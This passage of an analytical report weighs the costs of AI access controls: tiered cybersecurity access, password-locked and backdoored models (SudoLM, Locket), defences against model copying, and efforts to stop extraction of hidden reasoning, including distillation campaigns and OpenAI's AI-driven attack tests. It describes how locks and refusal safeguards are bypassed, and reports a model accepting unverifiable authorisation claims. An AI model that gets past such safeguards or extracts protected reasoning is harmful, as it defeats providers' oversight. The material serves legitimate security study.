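From this, paddo concludes that the safety mechanism is the weakest link in the product. The numbers don't fully support that, because the classifiers diverted the requests that looked most dangerous, and Fable 5.1 might have failed on some of those too. They do show, however, that a diverted user loses the protection of the more robust model. Anthropic also found that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks behaved slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

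OpenAI has made a similar change. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (April 2026) reported that the company was focusing less on restricting what its models can do and more on verifying who uses their most sensitive abilities. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) describes three levels of access. In its examples, the default GPT-5.5 refuses to write code that demonstrates a published software flaw, but may offer defensive help. The version for vetted defenders writes the code but refuses to try it on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which requires stronger verification, carries out the live test.

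OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, not to be significantly more capable, so approval gives users access to abilities the default model already has. OpenAI's examples show that access changes the model's answers, but they don't show how often the default model refuses legitimate security work.

Approval doesn't remove every restriction either. The version for vetted defenders still refuses to help steal credentials or deploy malware. A correct chip key can remove all errors because the designer doesn't mind what a licensed customer computes. An AI company does care how approved customers use its model, and a customer who has passed an identity check may still intend harm.

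### Passwords and paid features inside a model

Tiered access usually relies on software around the model, but researchers have also tried to train the lock into the model itself. *SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's knowledge into a public part, which anyone can ask about, and a privileged part, which requires a secret key. The key is a string of ten random tokens that an authorised user places in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's question.

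The model learns the key from examples. On privileged questions, training rewards a detailed answer over a refusal when the key is present, and a refusal when it is absent. On public questions, training rewards a helpful answer. This deliberately creates a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour.

Guessing the key would be hopeless, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would give about 10⁴⁵ possible keys, more than for a 128-bit chip lock. But the number of possible keys is a poor measure of security here, as it was for chips. On a chip, the key enters the computation through fixed gates, and the designer can prove what the correct key does. A language model has only learned to associate the key with certain answers, so there is no proof that it will refuse every privileged question without the key.

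In one test, SudoLM locked medical knowledge that only licensed health professionals were meant to unlock. Liu and colleagues report that the lock controlled access effectively and that the model kept its general usefulness. Their roughly 7,320 medical questions came from an online forum where patients consult doctors. If the lock works as intended, it refuses those same patients when they ask the model directly. These refusals follow the access rule, so they count as successes in a test of the lock, but the patients still don't get the model's answers.

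In *Locket*, He, Duddu and Asokan (2025) use a lock to let chatbot companies sell individual features, such as mathematics or programming, and have the model refuse requests for features a customer hasn't bought. They reject passwords because customers can share them and someone with the model's weights may be able to extract them.

They also examined four earlier password-locking methods, which did not include SudoLM. With the correct password, these methods restored the model's original performance on the locked feature, but they all made the model worse at other features, so even a user with the password bore some of the errors.

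Locket ties access to the customer's account. For each feature the customer has not bought, the provider attaches an adapter, a small set of changes to the model's weights that makes the model refuse requests for that feature. The researchers train each adapter to keep answers to ordinary questions close to the original model's. During training, they also disturb the model's internal signals in the way most likely to make it answer a locked request, and train it to refuse anyway.

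Each adapter strengthened the model's tendency to refuse, and combining them could make the model answer every prompt with a string of apologies. He and colleagues fixed this by capping the combined change in each layer of the model at the strength of the strongest single adapter.

With this limit, the model refused all requests for locked features in ordinary use, and attackers got past the lock in fewer than 5% of attempts. Performance on the unlocked features fell by less than 7%, and paying customers bear that loss. Someone who has bought mathematics but not programming uses a model with the adapter that locks programming, and that adapter can make the model slightly worse at mathematics. Only a customer who has bought every feature gets the original model with no adapters, just as the owner of a correctly keyed chip gets the original function.

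These results assume that attackers don't have the weights of the provider's model. He et al. note that people with the weights of a password-locked model can restore the locked features with further training. Similarly, a pirate with a chip's netlist can alter the circuit as well as query it.

A hardware-keyed neural network is designed for that situation. Its stored weights give useful answers only on a chip that holds the right key. This is the closest counterpart to logic locking, because the licensed user gets the full model and someone who steals the weights gets the errors. But machine-learning programs tolerate many small errors, as the processor experiment showed, so the lock has to damage the model heavily to make the stolen weights useless. A thief could also try to repair the damage with further training. And the key does not protect against extraction by querying, because a chip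 with the right key is itself an oracle.

### The costs of deciding who gets a key

A chip designer can give a working key to anyone who buys a chip, but an AI company that restricts dangerous abilities has to find out who its customers are, and failing to do so can affect all of them. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

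Checks also exclude people who would have used the model responsibly. Anthropic first offered its most capable cybersecurity models through Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 with about 50 partners and later added about 150 more organisations. Anthropic says in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that it wants to reach as many defenders as it safely can. But when version 5.1 came out in September, the cybersecurity programme did not yet offer Mythos. The life sciences programme accepted only US organisations, according to paddo, so a careful biologist elsewhere had the same access as an anonymous member of the public.

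A company can reduce this exclusion by selling a narrow service instead of open access. Anthropic's Claude Security uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code for flaws and suggest repairs, which a person then reviews. All of Anthropic's Enterprise customers can use the service without access to Mythos itself, so they get some of the benefit of the restricted abilities but can't give the model other tasks.

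People have a reason to steal approved access when it is valuable. From 1 June 2026, OpenAI required individual users of its most permissive cybersecurity models to turn on login protection that resists phishing, in which a thief tricks someone into revealing their credentials. Organisations could instead confirm that their own login systems had equivalent protection. Locket's customers don't enter a password in the prompt, but a thief who takes over an account still gets its features. The provider can suspend a stolen account quickly, whereas replacing a leaked SudoLM key would require further training because the model learned the key through training.

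Some attackers may not need to steal a key. If a model relaxes its restrictions because a user says they have permission, a false claim is enough to gain access. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it couldn't verify. Checking authorisation outside the conversation avoids this problem, provided the model doesn't also make exceptions of its own.

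Honest customers also give up some privacy. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Fable models for 30 days to monitor for misuse. It is preparing an alternative that monitors prompts and answers stored in the customer's own systems. By contrast, the owner of a licensed chip doesn't have to let the designer inspect the chip's inputs.

A key is useful only if some users are entitled to what it protects and others are not. This is often true of dangerous information, since a vaccine researcher may need facts about a virus that a provider would withhold from the public. It is rarely true of private details in the training data, which no customer should receive. A key also does little to stop someone from copying the model's abilities, because every paying customer is entitled to use them, and a company that plans to copy the model can pass an identity check and pay like any other customer. The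 provider then has to detect copying from account behavior or change its answers for honest customers too.

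## Can altered outputs stop model copying without harming users?

Several defences have cut the accuracy of copied image classifiers by 20 percentage points or more while reducing accuracy for the original model's users by only one or two points. Most of these results depend on the attacker sending unusual queries or learning from the exact probabilities in each answer. The same defences are much less effective against other attackers, and the published effects for language models are smaller still.

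### How a copy learns from answers

An image classifier typically returns a list of probabilities for each query, such as 90% cat, 7% dog and 3% fox. To copy it, an attacker collects many queries and their results and trains a new model on them. Each training step compares the copy's probabilities with the original's and adjusts the copy's weights to bring the two closer.

For each label i, there is a direction gᵢ in which changing the weights makes the copy more confident of that label. If the service gives label i the probability yᵢ, the training step is the weighted sum

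y₁g₁ + y₂g₂ + … + yₙgₙ.

The provider chooses the numbers yᵢ, so it can influence how each training step changes the copy. A user who only wants to know which animal is in the picture needs the right label to have the largest number, and may not notice if the other numbers change.

The simplest defence is to withhold most of the model's output probabilities. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (*How to Steer Your Adversary*, 2022) reported that OpenAI's service returned about 2% of the available information and AI21 Studio's 0.03%. They argue that this harms users who need to know how certain a model is, but they illustrate the harm without measuring it.

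Withholding probabilities also does little to prevent copying. *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) found that copies trained on the top label alone were often less than one percentage point worse than those trained on all the probabilities. The largest loss, 23.4 points, was on CUB200, a harder test with 200 bird species.

### Prediction poisoning

Orekondy and colleagues therefore proposed changing the probabilities instead of hiding them. For each query, their defence looks for altered probabilities that turn the attacker's training step as far as possible from its original direction. The sum of the differences between the true and altered probabilities can't exceed a limit ε. The provider can't see the attacker's copy, so it computes the directions on a stand-in network with random weights. The defence tries each label as a false answer, picks the one that would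 turn the step furthest, and mixes it into the true probabilities.

On handwritten digits, altering the outputs reduced accuracy for users by less than one point and cut the best copy's accuracy from 99.1% to 69.8%. On the bird test, accuracy fell by two points for users and from 65.1% to 41.9% for the copy.

These figures for users measure only whether the top label is right, and the probabilities can change a great deal. Keeping the copy of the digit classifier below 80% accuracy required a total change of 0.95 in the probabilities, on a scale where 2 means the true and altered answers have nothing in common. Nearly half the probability had moved to other labels, so the answers were of little use to anyone who needed to know the classifier's confidence.

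This also explains why accuracy can drop suddenly. If a classifier is almost certain of its answer, the right label stays on top until about half of the probability has been moved to a wrong one. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) found that strengthening prediction poisoning made accuracy for users drop steeply to zero. At that setting, the copies of the digit classifier and of a flower classifier were more accurate than the service itself. They were still right about half the time, because the altered answers remained correlated with the true ones.

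Orekondy and colleagues also tested attackers who adapted to the defence. The most successful attacker's copy was still nine percentage points worse than it would have been without the defence. A variant that never changed the top label for users also left it unchanged for attackers, who regained up to 100% of the original performance.

### Misleading answers to unusual queries

Prediction poisoning changes every answer, including those given to honest users. Kariyappa and Qureshi tried to spare these users by changing only the answers to queries that look unrelated to the model's task. They observed that attackers without suitable data send whatever pictures they have, such as photographs of cats to a classifier of dog breeds. The classifier is usually less confident about such pictures, so the defense checks its highest probability. If that is above a threshold, the user gets the classifier's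 unaltered answer. If it is below, the answer comes from a second model that the provider has trained to be wrong.

A stricter threshold catches more hostile queries but also misleads more honest users whose pictures are blurred or atypical. On a test with 17 kinds of flowers, the original classifier was right 98.2% of the time. At a setting that reduced this to about 91%, the copy was right only 14.3% of the time, not far above the 6% expected from guessing. With prediction poisoning, the copy reached 63.6% for the same drop in users' accuracy. At gentler settings, the threshold-based defence lowered copies' accuracy by up to 40% while lowering users' accuracy by less than 0.5%.

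These measurements all use legitimate queries that resemble the training data. A customer who submits a legitimate but unusual picture would get a deliberately wrong answer, and the accuracy figures don't include such cases.

Adaptive misinformation and point-function locks both confine errors to few inputs. But SARLock, a point-function lock, spreads its errors evenly across inputs, whereas adaptive misinformation concentrates them on the inputs an attacker is likely to send. An error in a locked circuit helps the attacker by revealing that a key is wrong, while a wrong answer from the service hinders the attacker by corrupting the data used to train the copy. A few wrong answers have little effect, so the provider needs to give many of them, on inputs that honest users rarely send.

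### What users pay at several strengths

Mazeika and colleagues compared both defences with plain random noise at settings where users lost one, two or five percentage points of accuracy. The attackers drew their queries from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The services classified small images into 10 categories (CIFAR-10) or 100 (CIFAR-100). The table gives the copy's accuracy at each setting.

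| Test and defence | 1 point lost | 2 points lost | 5 points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random noise | 90.2% | 89.7% | 89.4% |
| CIFAR-10, adaptive misinformation | 89.6% | 88.1% | 83.7% |
| CIFAR-10, prediction poisoning | 87.4% | 83.6% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-100, random noise | 61.5% | 61.4% | 60.2% |
| CIFAR-100, adaptive misinformation | 61.8% | 59.4% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-100, prediction poisoning | 57.0% | 53.2% | 50.8% |

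The measured trade-off is less favourable than the original papers suggest. With very slight noise, the copies reached 91.0% and 63.8% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, prediction poisoning lowered the copy's accuracy by roughly three percentage points for each point that users lost. Even when users lost five points, the copy was right more than three quarters of the time.

The better defence also depends on the task. On the bird test, when each defence lowered users' accuracy by two points, the copy's accuracy was 41.4% with adaptive misinformation and 47.7% with prediction poisoning. With very slight noise, the copy reached 58.7%, so prediction poisoning lowered its accuracy by about 11 points on this test, compared with 23 in Orekondy and colleagues' own experiment.

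Mazeika and colleagues proposed a third method, gradient redirection, which pushes the attacker's training step in a direction the provider chooses. Prediction poisoning needs a separate calculation for every possible label, which is impractical for a language model that chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. Gradient redirection finds the best alteration with about as much computation as three extra runs of the stand-in network. In their tests, it damaged copies more than the older defences did for most levels of harm to users.

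### Training a model that is hard to imitate

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, abandoned the assumption that attackers send unusual queries. Large models now learn from so much public data, they argue, that an attacker may have similar data. Their defence replaces the original model with one trained for two goals at once. On ordinary inputs, it should agree with the original. On distorted versions of the training images, which stand in for an attacker's queries, it should be hard for a copy to match. In symbols, training minimises

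(disagreement with the original) − λ × (disagreement with a simulated copy),

where a larger λ puts more weight on frustrating the copy. The simulated copy keeps learning while the defence trains against it. The provider trains three such models with different designs and gives users the average of their answers.

The table compares the accuracy users get with the accuracy of copied models. In the rows marked "labels only", the copy learned from the service's top label, without probabilities.

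| | No defence | Prediction poisoning | MISLEADER |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: users | 94.9% | 94.6% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10: copy, probabilities | 87.4% | 78.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10: copy, labels only | 84.7% | 84.1% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-100: users | 76.7% | 75.4% | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-100: copy, probabilities | 58.7% | 38.7% | 15.3% |
| CIFAR-100: copy, labels only | 72.6% | 71.8% | 55.8% |

MISLEADER gave users slightly more accurate outputs than the single original model. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gain to combining several models, which often improves accuracy. The comparison doesn't show whether the defense itself reduces accuracy, because three models trained without the goal of resisting copying might have been more accurate still. The provider also has to run three models for every query.

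The label-only rows show how much the older methods depended on copies learning from probabilities. Prediction poisoning lowered the accuracy of copies trained only on labels by less than one point, and gradient redirection left the CIFAR-10 copy at 84.3%. MISLEADER still lowered accuracy by 14 to 17 points, but on CIFAR-10 that is less than a third of its effect on copies trained on probabilities.

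The attackers in this table generated between 8 million and 200 million artificial queries per test. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the defence performs when hostile queries resemble honest ones, which is the situation that motivated it. Cheng and colleagues ran a separate test with queries similar to the training data and report that MISLEADER beat the other defences, often by more than five points. They leave attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

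### Altering the text of a language model

Many language models return only text, so their providers have no probabilities to disguise, but they can still change which words the model chooses. Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this as the model writes. It uses a stand-in model to estimate how a copy would learn from the text, and steers word choice to make the answer less useful for training, though it should still be good for the user.

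*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) includes antidistillation sampling in a benchmark of six extraction attacks and ten defences. Three of the defences alter answers to hinder training, three look for suspicious queries, three give answers hidden marks that a copy should inherit, and one compares finished models. Besides antidistillation sampling, the first group contains DOGe, which trains the model's output layer to produce text that is harder to learn from, and Trace Rewriting, which rewrites each answer before the user sees it.

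Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested these three defenses against three of the attacks. Each attacker sent 1,000 queries to Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, and used the answers to train Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family. The table shows each copy's average accuracy on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Attack | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
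|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD (direct imitation) | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| QEDKS (writes its own queries) | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| SODA (learns from comparisons) | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

Only one of the nine combinations lowered the copy's accuracy by more than about one point. In that combination, antidistillation sampling lowered the QEDKS copy's accuracy by 3.5 points and made its answers much less like the original's. In two cases the copy improved slightly. The benchmark gives one figure per combination without a margin of error, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

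Another reason to be cautious about these numbers is that the copies started as capable models, so the attacks may have taught them little that these tests measure. In a related experiment with Llama models, the SeqKD copy scored 60.7% after 100 queries and 60.5% after 10,000. If a hundred times as many genuine answers barely changed the score, spoiled answers could hardly lower it much. The benchmark therefore gives little reason to believe that these defences protect a model's abilities, but it doesn't show that they would fail against a much larger copying effort.

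It also doesn't establish a trade-off with ordinary use, because Liu, Zhao and colleagues measured only the copied models and did not report how much worse the altered answers were for users.

### Decoy topics

Knowledge honeypots leave the original answer intact and are meant to waste the attacker's queries. For *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) prepared up to 1,500 decoy topics per field that were true but useless, such as humoral pathology, the obsolete theory that disease comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids. The answer on each decoy topic mentions three others. The service gives each session a suspicion score based on the wording, length and number of its queries. Once the score passes a threshold, the service adds a sentence about one of the decoy topics to each normal answer. An attack program that takes its next questions from earlier answers may then ask about one decoy after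 another.

Dai and Dong tested this on GPT-4.1 with medical, financial and legal questions and attackers limited to 500 queries. The copy's average rate of agreement with the original fell from 44.0% to 37.8%, and on one set of medical exam questions it fell from 62.3% to 54.1%.

They report no loss for legitimate users, because none of 8,242 honest queries triggered the defence. But those queries were benchmark questions, not messages from people in long conversations. For heavy legitimate users, Dai and Dong report that 95% of suspicion scores were at or below 0.57, just under the threshold of 0.6. That figure doesn't show how many of the remaining 5% crossed the threshold. A false alarm would do little harm, since the user would still get the normal answer, with an irrelevant sentence at the end.

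Changing the threshold did not produce a simple exchange between protection and false alarms:

| Threshold | Honest queries flagged | Copy's agreement (62.3% without the defence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.2% | 59.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 56.4% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 54.1% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 63.7% |

The lowest threshold flagged more honest queries than any other and protected the model less than a threshold of 0.6 did. At 0.7, the defence did not start until the attacker's 115th query, and its benefit disappeared.

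In the same experiments, prediction poisoning made a language model's answers 2.1% worse for users and lowered the copy's average agreement with the model by only 1.4 points, to 42.6%. On one financial test, agreement rose from 28.4% to 33.7%, so the altered answers may have helped the copy.

Dai and Dong also write that active defences, including MISLEADER, typically make a service worse for legitimate users. They did not test MISLEADER, and its own published figures show users gaining accuracy. They assert this trade-off without measuring it, unlike the 2.1% loss they found for prediction poisoning.

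### Watching the traffic

A provider can also leave every answer unchanged until it has evidence of copying. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, look for this evidence in large groups of queries, because a single hostile query often looks ordinary. Their detector turns each query into a vector that represents its meaning, then compares a window of 1,500 queries with samples of past honest traffic. The score is

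(average similarity within the window) + (average similarity within the honest sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the two).

If both sets come from the same kind of traffic, the score is close to zero. The detector raises an alarm when the score is higher than 95% of the scores from comparing honest samples with each other, so the provider can set it up without examples of attacks.

| Share of hostile queries in the window | Windows that raise an alarm |
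|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

The detector's threshold trades detection against false alarms. On five representative pairs of honest and hostile traffic, lowering it from the 95th to the 90th percentile raised detection from 74.4% to 83.6% when 5% of the traffic was hostile. False alarms rose from zero to 1.6%. Across all 14 pairs, another detector caught 70.5% of windows with 5% hostile traffic, but it also flagged 14.2% of entirely honest windows.

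The alarm rate understates how much honest users could lose. If 5% of the queries in a 1,500-query window are hostile, the window contains 75 hostile queries and 1,425 honest ones, and the detector doesn't identify which are which. If these queries come from many accounts and the provider slows or alters all the answers, most of the people affected are honest users. Liu, Guo and Dong measured the alarms but not the effect of any response to them.

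The detector also needs a clean record of past traffic. When 5% of the supposedly honest sample was hostile, it flagged 62.7% of honest windows.

In one test on classifying film reviews, attackers who adapted lowered detection from 84% to 70% when 5% of queries were hostile, but their copy's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 67.4%. Detection stayed at 100% when at least a tenth of the queries were hostile. The researchers consider this test representative, not exhaustive, and expect that stronger attackers could do better.

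### When honest and hostile queries look alike

If an attacker's queries follow the same distribution as honest users' queries, any rule that makes 10% of the attacker's answers wrong also makes 10% of honest users' answers wrong. Random errors at that rate don't stop an attacker from copying a simple classifier. Karchmer's proof about small decision trees relies on the attacker's queries following the honest distribution.

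Kariyappa and Qureshi argue that their defence would still hold because an attacker with no reliable source of ordinary-looking pictures would need many more queries. They did not test this, and Mazeika and colleagues doubt that attackers generally lack such data. Kariyappa and Qureshi also describe, but did not test, how the provider could respond to attackers who try to recognise the false answers.

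The newer work includes direct tests. Honeypots reduced a copy's agreement with the original by about eight points when the attacker based each question on earlier answers. When the attacker's questions resembled the benchmark's, the reduction was 0.9 points with a standard deviation of 1.1, which is compatible with no effect. Dai and Dong also tried five kinds of attackers who knew about the defence. The most successful kind cut the defence's effect from 8.2 points to 1.1.

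Query detectors showed the same weakness in the October benchmark. Liu, Guo and Dong's detector flagged every batch of queries from QEDKS, which generates its own queries, but none from SeqKD, which draws on a pool of ordinary questions. Two older detectors each caught 5% of the SeqKD batches, and one of them also flagged one of the four benign batches used to check for false alarms.

Small batch size was probably not the main reason for the failure. The batches contained only 50 queries, compared with 1,500 in the June study, and differences are harder to detect in smaller samples. But the detector in the June study still caught nearly all purely hostile windows of only 100 queries, because those queries came from noticeably different sources than the honest ones.

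Defences that exploit how attackers use answers, such as prediction poisoning and MISLEADER, can work even when attackers send the same kinds of queries as honest users. But they depend on the attacker learning from something that honest users can do without. Probabilities are the clearest example, and the label-only results show how much protection is lost when a copy can be trained without them. What users need and what attackers learn from overlap even more with text, because a clear explanation helps a student for much the same reason that it helps train a copy.

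A provider may instead try to prove after the fact that another model is a copy. In the October benchmark, hiding marks in the answers changed the copies' accuracy by less than one point, but the marks often left no clear trace in the copy. Two adaptive attacks weakened the evidence from one kind of mark, and they lowered the copy's accuracy by up to 11 points across the three kinds. The method that compares finished models did worse than chance. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested it by pairing each of three copies with each of four unrelated models, and the copy looked more closely related to the original in only two of the 12 pairings.

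## What has it cost to stop models revealing their hidden reasoning?

OpenAI and Anthropic report that new defences have cut the extraction of their models' hidden reasoning by roughly 90% or more, but the harm to honest users is only partly known. Anthropic says it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, while OpenAI's report doesn't include this figure. Other drawbacks are harder to measure. Developers have had to change software that edits earlier parts of a conversation, and users see a summary instead of the full reasoning.

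### Why providers hide it

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, can include intermediate results that don't appear in the answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) calls it protected reasoning and warns that extracting it helps others reproduce a model's abilities.

A provider can withhold a language model's reasoning without changing the final answer, just as it can withhold a classifier's probabilities. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the user gets the model's unaltered answer and a summary of its reasoning. This adds no marks to the earlier grid, but it denies every user a second output, the full reasoning.

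Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) argues that copying models is a safety problem because companies have released distilled models that approach leading models' abilities without comparable safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes the same argument in *Adversarial Distillation*. Developers of leading models also have a commercial reason to hide the reasoning, since a competitor who copies a model avoids much of the cost of developing one.

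### What a copy can learn without the reasoning

Hiding a model's reasoning protects it only if other models learn much less from its answers and summaries than from the reasoning itself. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) compared small models trained on full reasoning with the same models trained on final answers alone, using GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (competition problems).

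| Model trained as the copy | GSM8K, full reasoning | GSM8K, answers only | MATH, full reasoning | MATH, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1% | 4.2% | 8.2% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7% | 5.2% | 15.4% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9% | 6.1% | 44.2% | 10.4% |

In five of the six cases, withholding the reasoning hurt the copy more than rewriting it did.

These figures probably overstate the protection. A model trained to reply with a bare number learns to skip the working, which makes it worse at problems it could otherwise have solved. This happened in *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026), where a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 10,000 full answers from a larger one scored 67.8% on a maths test. Trained instead on those answers with the working removed, it scored 31.4%, which was worse than before any training. A company that saw its model deteriorate like this would train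 it differently, and Jiang expects more capable attackers to recover part of the loss.

Removing the reasoning did not protect programming ability. The copy scored 91.5% on a programming test when trained with the reasoning and 93.9% when trained without it. Jiang suggests that code already contains the logic of the solution, so a copy can learn from the program alone.

Jiang also measured the effect on users. With the working removed, the original model's maths score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. Deleting text after a model has finished can't turn a right answer into a wrong one, so the filter must often have removed the answer too, or the model must have answered without working the problem out. The model in this test had its separate reasoning mode switched off and did its working in the visible answer. Commercial services let the model reason first and then hide the text, so this drop doesn't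 show how much their users would lose. The low score also casts doubt on the copy's 31.4%, because some of that fall may come from training on damaged answers.

The evidence on summaries is mixed. In tests with open models, whose full reasoning was available for comparison, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* found that summaries leaked enough for a copy to reason as well as one trained on the full text. Simple attacks that seem to fail straight after distillation can also become effective after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, so a defence tested only before this step can look stronger than it is.

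OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, includes an experiment whose result supports hiding the full text of a model's reasoning. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the details. OpenAI had one of its strongest models carry out programming and defensive security work. It then trained two copies of another model, one on summaries of the stronger model's reasoning and one on the full reasoning, and tested both on cybersecurity tasks.

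| Test | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6% | 38.4% |

These scores come from the setting with the highest token limit, about 520,000 per copy. With about 16,000 tokens, the order on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning was reversed, with the copy trained on summaries scoring 18.0% and the copy trained on full reasoning scoring 13.6%. Training on the full reasoning seems to help mainly when the copy can think at length.

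OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning limits how much ability a copy can acquire. The results support that, but after reinforcement learning the copy trained on summaries reached 73% of the other copy's score on one test and 80% on a second. OpenAI trained it directly on the summaries, so a determined competitor might gain more ability from them.

### The campaigns of 2026

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of copying its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average is under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer could easily exceed. Anthropic says the campaigns stood out because many accounts sent very similar requests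 targeting the same few abilities.

Hidden reasoning was only one of the targets. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek sought material for training models to reason, and that Moonshot tried to recover Claude's reasoning in a later phase. MiniMax, which accounted for about four-fifths of the traffic, targeted programming and the use of software tools. If Jiang's result for programming applies to larger models, hiding the reasoning would do little against a campaign like MiniMax's.

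Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence, mostly from account and network data that outsiders can't inspect. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee that OpenAI and Google had also reported such campaigns, and that all three companies treated them as a breach of their terms of service.

The US government went further in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six companies in a joint advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the advisory, these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and list the extraction of reasoning among the more advanced tactics.

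At least one detail in the advisory can't be right as written. The agencies state that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train its R1 and V3 models, but R1 came out in early 2025, and neither GPT-5 nor Claude Sonnet 4.5 was available until later that year. The wider accusation still agrees with what Anthropic and OpenAI report from their own services, but the error is a reason not to rely on the advisory for which models were copied or when.

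China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations on 9 September. It said they lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, by a researcher at the American institute Ai2, also calls distillation an industry standard, and describes its use through commercial services as a long-standing grey area. But distilling a model through false accounts can still break a contract, even if the technique is common.

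On 30 September, OpenAI described a campaign aimed at hidden reasoning that had begun in the first week of July. The operators obtained the reasoning by manipulating the models themselves, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into stored conversations. 日本時事新聞 adds that more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July, and that OpenAI attributes the core of the campaign to people connected with Moonshot. The 16,000 figure counts attempts rather than successes. It averages about four per user, so a filter that judged each account by its own history would have had very little evidence to use.

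### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI measured its progress by having six AI models act as attackers. The models had only the information an outside customer would have, and could change their approach in response to what they saw. The table shows the average success rates that 日本時事新聞 reports.

| What the attacker tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
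| Reasoning from earlier requests | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning on the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The figure of 0.2% covers only the first kind of attack. For the second, about one attempt in 110 still succeeded.

Both rates are low enough to make bulk copying difficult. If each of the 16,000 requests in July had been a separate attempt of the first kind, a success rate of 54.0% would have produced about 8,600 pieces of reasoning. A rate of 0.2% would have produced 32, too few for a competitor to train a capable model.

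OpenAI changed several things at once. It trained the newer model to recognise and decline attempts to obtain its reasoning, while still answering ordinary requests for an explanation. Separate classifiers check incoming requests and the model's outputs. The service also ties each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it, and prevents older, less protected models from reading the reasoning of newer ones. OpenAI also looks for groups of related accounts and closes them together.

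The published figures don't show how much of the fall came from training and how much from the filters and other controls, because the table's two columns differ in both the model and its safeguards. Account closures probably contributed little, since they depend on patterns across many real accounts and the test used staged attempts. Running the same attacks on GPT-6 Astra with the new safeguards would help separate the effect of training from that of the remaining controls. OpenAI has started adding some of these safeguards to that model.

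The division matters to users because the two methods fail in different ways. A badly trained model might refuse a student who asks how it solved an equation, whereas an oversensitive classifier would block the request before the model could answer. 日本時事新聞 points out that OpenAI's document doesn't give the share of legitimate requests wrongly stopped. Without that figure, the success rates can't be used to judge the trade-off, because a service that refused every request would score 0% on the same test.

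### Anthropic's defences

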